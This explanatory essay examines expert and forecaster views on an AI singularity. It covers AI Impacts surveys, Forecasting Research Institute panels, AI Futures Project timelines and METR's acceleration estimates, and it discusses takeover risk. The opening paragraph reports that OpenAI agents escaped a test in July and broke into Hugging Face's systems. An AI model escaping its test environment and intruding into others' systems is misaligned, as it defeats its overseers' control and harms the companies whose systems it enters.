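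Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, addressed Musk's first example, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crowcroft blamed incompetent security and saw no sign of superintelligence. This seems a fair reply, since breaking through weak defences doesn't show whether a system can build a better successor. He also said that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long used software to improve software. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, made programmers faster but could not propose better compilers. AI systems that suggest improvements to AI are different in that respect, and Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly taking over most of the work of improving AI.

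He suspects that company leaders talk about the singularity to keep up the hype, and they do have a motive. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above the offer price. Yet in August Anthropic publicly understated its acceleration compared with its private figures, the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply seeking hype. Commercial interests don't all favour the same position, either. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed the Anthropic chief executive's call for a slowdown, though he could hold that view on policy whether or not he expected runaway progress.

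The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he says, the future looks steep and the past flat, so feeling that we have reached a turning point is no evidence that we have. This is a good answer to Altman and anyone else who argues from how fast progress seems. It does not apply to METR's method, which compares the pace of progress in two periods on the same scale. If the index kept rising by the same number of points each year, the method would show no change in pace. Repeating the comparison every year, with unreleased models included, could detect an intelligence explosion while it was happening, provided the company allowed someone to publish the result.

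## How likely do experts and forecasters think a singularity is, and by when?

People who name a year for the singularity often mean different events, such as the arrival of a machine that matches people, the arrival of one that far surpasses them, or the day an AI company no longer needs human researchers. Few forecasters have given a probability for runaway progress itself, so most evidence about expert opinion comes from forecasts of steps that could lead to it.

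### Dates from before language models

| Forecast | Event | Date | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Expired |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | Before 2010 | The hardware arrived, human-level AI did not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | About four years left |
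| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Open; he repeated both dates in 2024 |

Good's forecast is the only one that has clearly failed. But he said only that such a machine was more likely than not. Events given a 60% chance, for example, should fail to happen four times in ten, so one miss doesn't show that his odds were unreasonable.

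In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computers would keep improving at the same rate and estimated that human-level AI would need about ten trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed by the early 2000s, but nobody had a program that gave them human-level intelligence. By then, Moravec had already moved his predicted date for human-level AI to 2040.

Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. This gives him a threshold for dating the singularity, which an exponential curve alone does not provide, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that power.

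### Do AI researchers accept the argument?

The most direct figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016 and published in 2017. The respondents, who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, rated how likely an argument much like Good's was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years.

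| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of respondents leaned against the argument and 29% leaned towards it. If each of the five answers covers an equal part of the scale from 0 to 100%, with midpoints of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, the average is 43%. The argument assumes that AI does nearly all research, so this average isn't the probability of an explosion this century. Someone could find the argument convincing and still doubt that AI would ever do that much research.

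AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply. thezvi objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that such machines would be vastly better from the first day, because they would have overtaken people at most tasks long before the last one. The objection has some merit, though respondents may have taken "vastly" to mean a gap like the one between a person and a mouse.

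*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Some of the disagreement may be over what the term means. The paper defines an explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". But a researcher could expect exponential growth without expecting each round of improvement to come sooner than the last.

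The singularity has become a respectable research subject. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Their involvement shows that prominent researchers take the possibility seriously, but not that they consider it likely.

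Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. The poll described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human intervention. About 26% of respondents thought this already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. With so few respondents, the 26% could easily be off by eight points either way. The description also doesn't require progress to accelerate, so these answers can't be added to the 2016 figures as support for an intelligence explosion.

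### When will machines match people?

In September 2026, AI Impacts published its latest survey round, which 1,580 researchers had answered in December 2024. For each round, the table shows the years by which respondents thought two milestones had a 50% chance of being reached. The round sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and from Korzekwa, who co-wrote the journal article on the 2023 round.

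| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better could do every job. Yet the 2024 respondents expected machines to do every task better in 16 years, but to be able to do every job only in 72. Portfolio notes that the survey's authors can't fully explain the difference. Either forecast could be reported accurately on its own, but the two give very different impressions of what AI researchers expect.

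The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers, and also superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its latest figures on general intelligence come from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does two things:

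- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives rough overall chances:

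| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This leaves about a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. It also means that the panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% after 2050, in about 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

These products are only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%.

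None of these figures is a forecast of a singularity, but multiplying the panel's 80% by the 43% average from 2016 gives about a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100. The estimate is crude because it combines answers that two groups gave ten years apart and ignores explosions that begin with narrow research machines.

The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, a question closer to that of a singularity. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, whose top level is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave that level an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. Experts gave the highest chance, 35%, to a level comparable to electricity. Some of them apparently expect AGI by 2040 without an immediate break in history.

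### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its members distinguish three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
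- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

Their dates have moved in both directions:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
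| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The first row is the scenario AI 2027, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a later median at the time and expected superhuman coders in 2030. 一色 (2026) explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December dates came from a model that took more account of shortages of power, chips and data centres. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI will help with research before coding is fully automated. AI Futures Project's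 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of the delay.

The August medians are very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for an automated coder as June 2027 and October 2070. A simple version of their method shows why the range is so wide. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. If the speed-up in August 2026 was 1.2 times instead, the coder arrives in May 2029. If it was 2 times but the gain doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030. Staff surveys and experiments disagree enough to allow either change.

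In November the group responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

The group's forecasts changed by more than the five months reported in the press. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The five-month figure refers to how far the group thinks AI-driven acceleration is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

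Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several calculations. Keeping only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these calculations rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February 2027 median also assumes that METR's estimate is right, and it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the true speed-up was near the bottom of METR's range, the model needed no such correction. The group says it hasn't reached strong conclusions about why its model was wrong.

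These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause or a new law wouldn't prove them wrong. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano now sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such early dates outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are a few years away.

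### How long from human level to far beyond it?

Whether a singularity would be sudden depends less on these dates than on the interval between them.

| Forecast | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, 2029 | Singularity, 2045 | 16 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, 2040 | Far beyond human, 2050 | 10 years |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder, May 2031 | Superintelligence, July 2034 | 3 years 2 months |
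| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Past human level, mid-2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Under a year |

The December gap is measured from automated coding, which would probably come before AGI, so the implied gap from AGI to superintelligence is shorter than three years. In Tom Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives within about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

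In August the group adjusted its intervals both up and down. Better research methods help only after a company has trained a new model with them, and including this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also assumed a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the step from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months. Lifland shortened his forecast, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, which would speed up slow takeoffs. If "sudden" means within a few years, the group expects a sudden singularity. Kurzweil expects a gradual one, although his date for human-level AI is only a couple of years later than theirs.

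### Why the groups disagree

Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A laboratory could have a superhuman AI researcher that can't do a lawyer's job, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would not count it as AGI. But top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding a standard as the panel's AGI, apart from the panel's conditions on price and commercial availability. The AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A company might keep such a system to itself for a year or two but is unlikely to do so for a decade, so the two groups must also disagree about when the technology will exist.

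They also had different evidence. The panel answered before METR's report, and the 2024 survey is older still. Newer evidence can't fully explain the difference either, because in August, before METR published anything about Anthropic's speed-up, the AI Futures Project already expected automated coders between 2027 and 2030.

The choice of respondents probably matters more. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in 2024, and about 10% answered. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. This could make the dates too late if people inside the companies know of progress that outsiders don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that people optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it and therefore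 to be asked. Korzekwa and co-authors checked the 2023 survey for uneven response rates and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This eases concern about who replied, but the check didn't cover who was invited.

The AI Futures Project doesn't try to represent a profession. Mother Jones describes the alarmed forecasters as a small world, in which Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. People who read the same reports and discuss them together can all make the same mistake, so agreement on 2027 among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's broad panel of experts was deeply divided: a quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

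Small changes in wording can change what a forecast means. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats the panel's result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. According to a correction quoted in *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say the world most resembled that scenario. Someone certain that AI would progress slowly might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The 80% for AGI also depends on what other panelists will agree to, so it partly measures how people expect a future debate to turn out.

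Forecasters can have financial or political reasons to favor certain dates. Wladawsky-Berger notes that heads of leading AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the panel did. They may know more than the panel, but early dates also attract investors. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely after calculating how fast progress would have to be. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause, which seems more urgent if the date is 2027. These interests are a reason to check the calculations, but they don't show whether the forecasts are too early or too late.

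### Have they been too cautious or too bold?

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will do every task better than people have moved earlier with every new survey, by 19 years in total between 2016 and 2024. When new evidence arrives, well-calibrated forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that the researchers were too cautious, though the first was only two years and different people answered each time.

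The panel's recent forecasts suggest the same. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still running. The experts also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That is about 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take less than six months at four months per doubling, or about nine months at the slower rate since 2019. The experts must have expected either a sharp slowdown or a much longer wait before METR could measure such a result.

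In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write up AI 2027, considers those predictions mostly right. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but the wave of AI propaganda he expected had not appeared by April 2025.

Progress has so far been slower than AI 2027 predicted. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that it was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures used, but individual measures varied widely. A critic on Second Thoughts pointed out that, in an earlier grading, AI's help with research was only 17% of the predicted level, while measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the leading AI company's revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group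 later calculated that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If that is correct, AI's help with research is ahead of the scenario, which also removes the largest shortfall.

Forecasters may therefore have underestimated test scores while overestimating what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that influential forecasts and benchmarks greatly overstate AI's abilities in real work. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI, where tasks are messier and have no ready-made automatic check. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Because the November forecasts depend heavily on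 Anthropic's progress, his evidence is a good reason to doubt that the industry as a whole is on the 2027 path, but it can't show whether Anthropic is.
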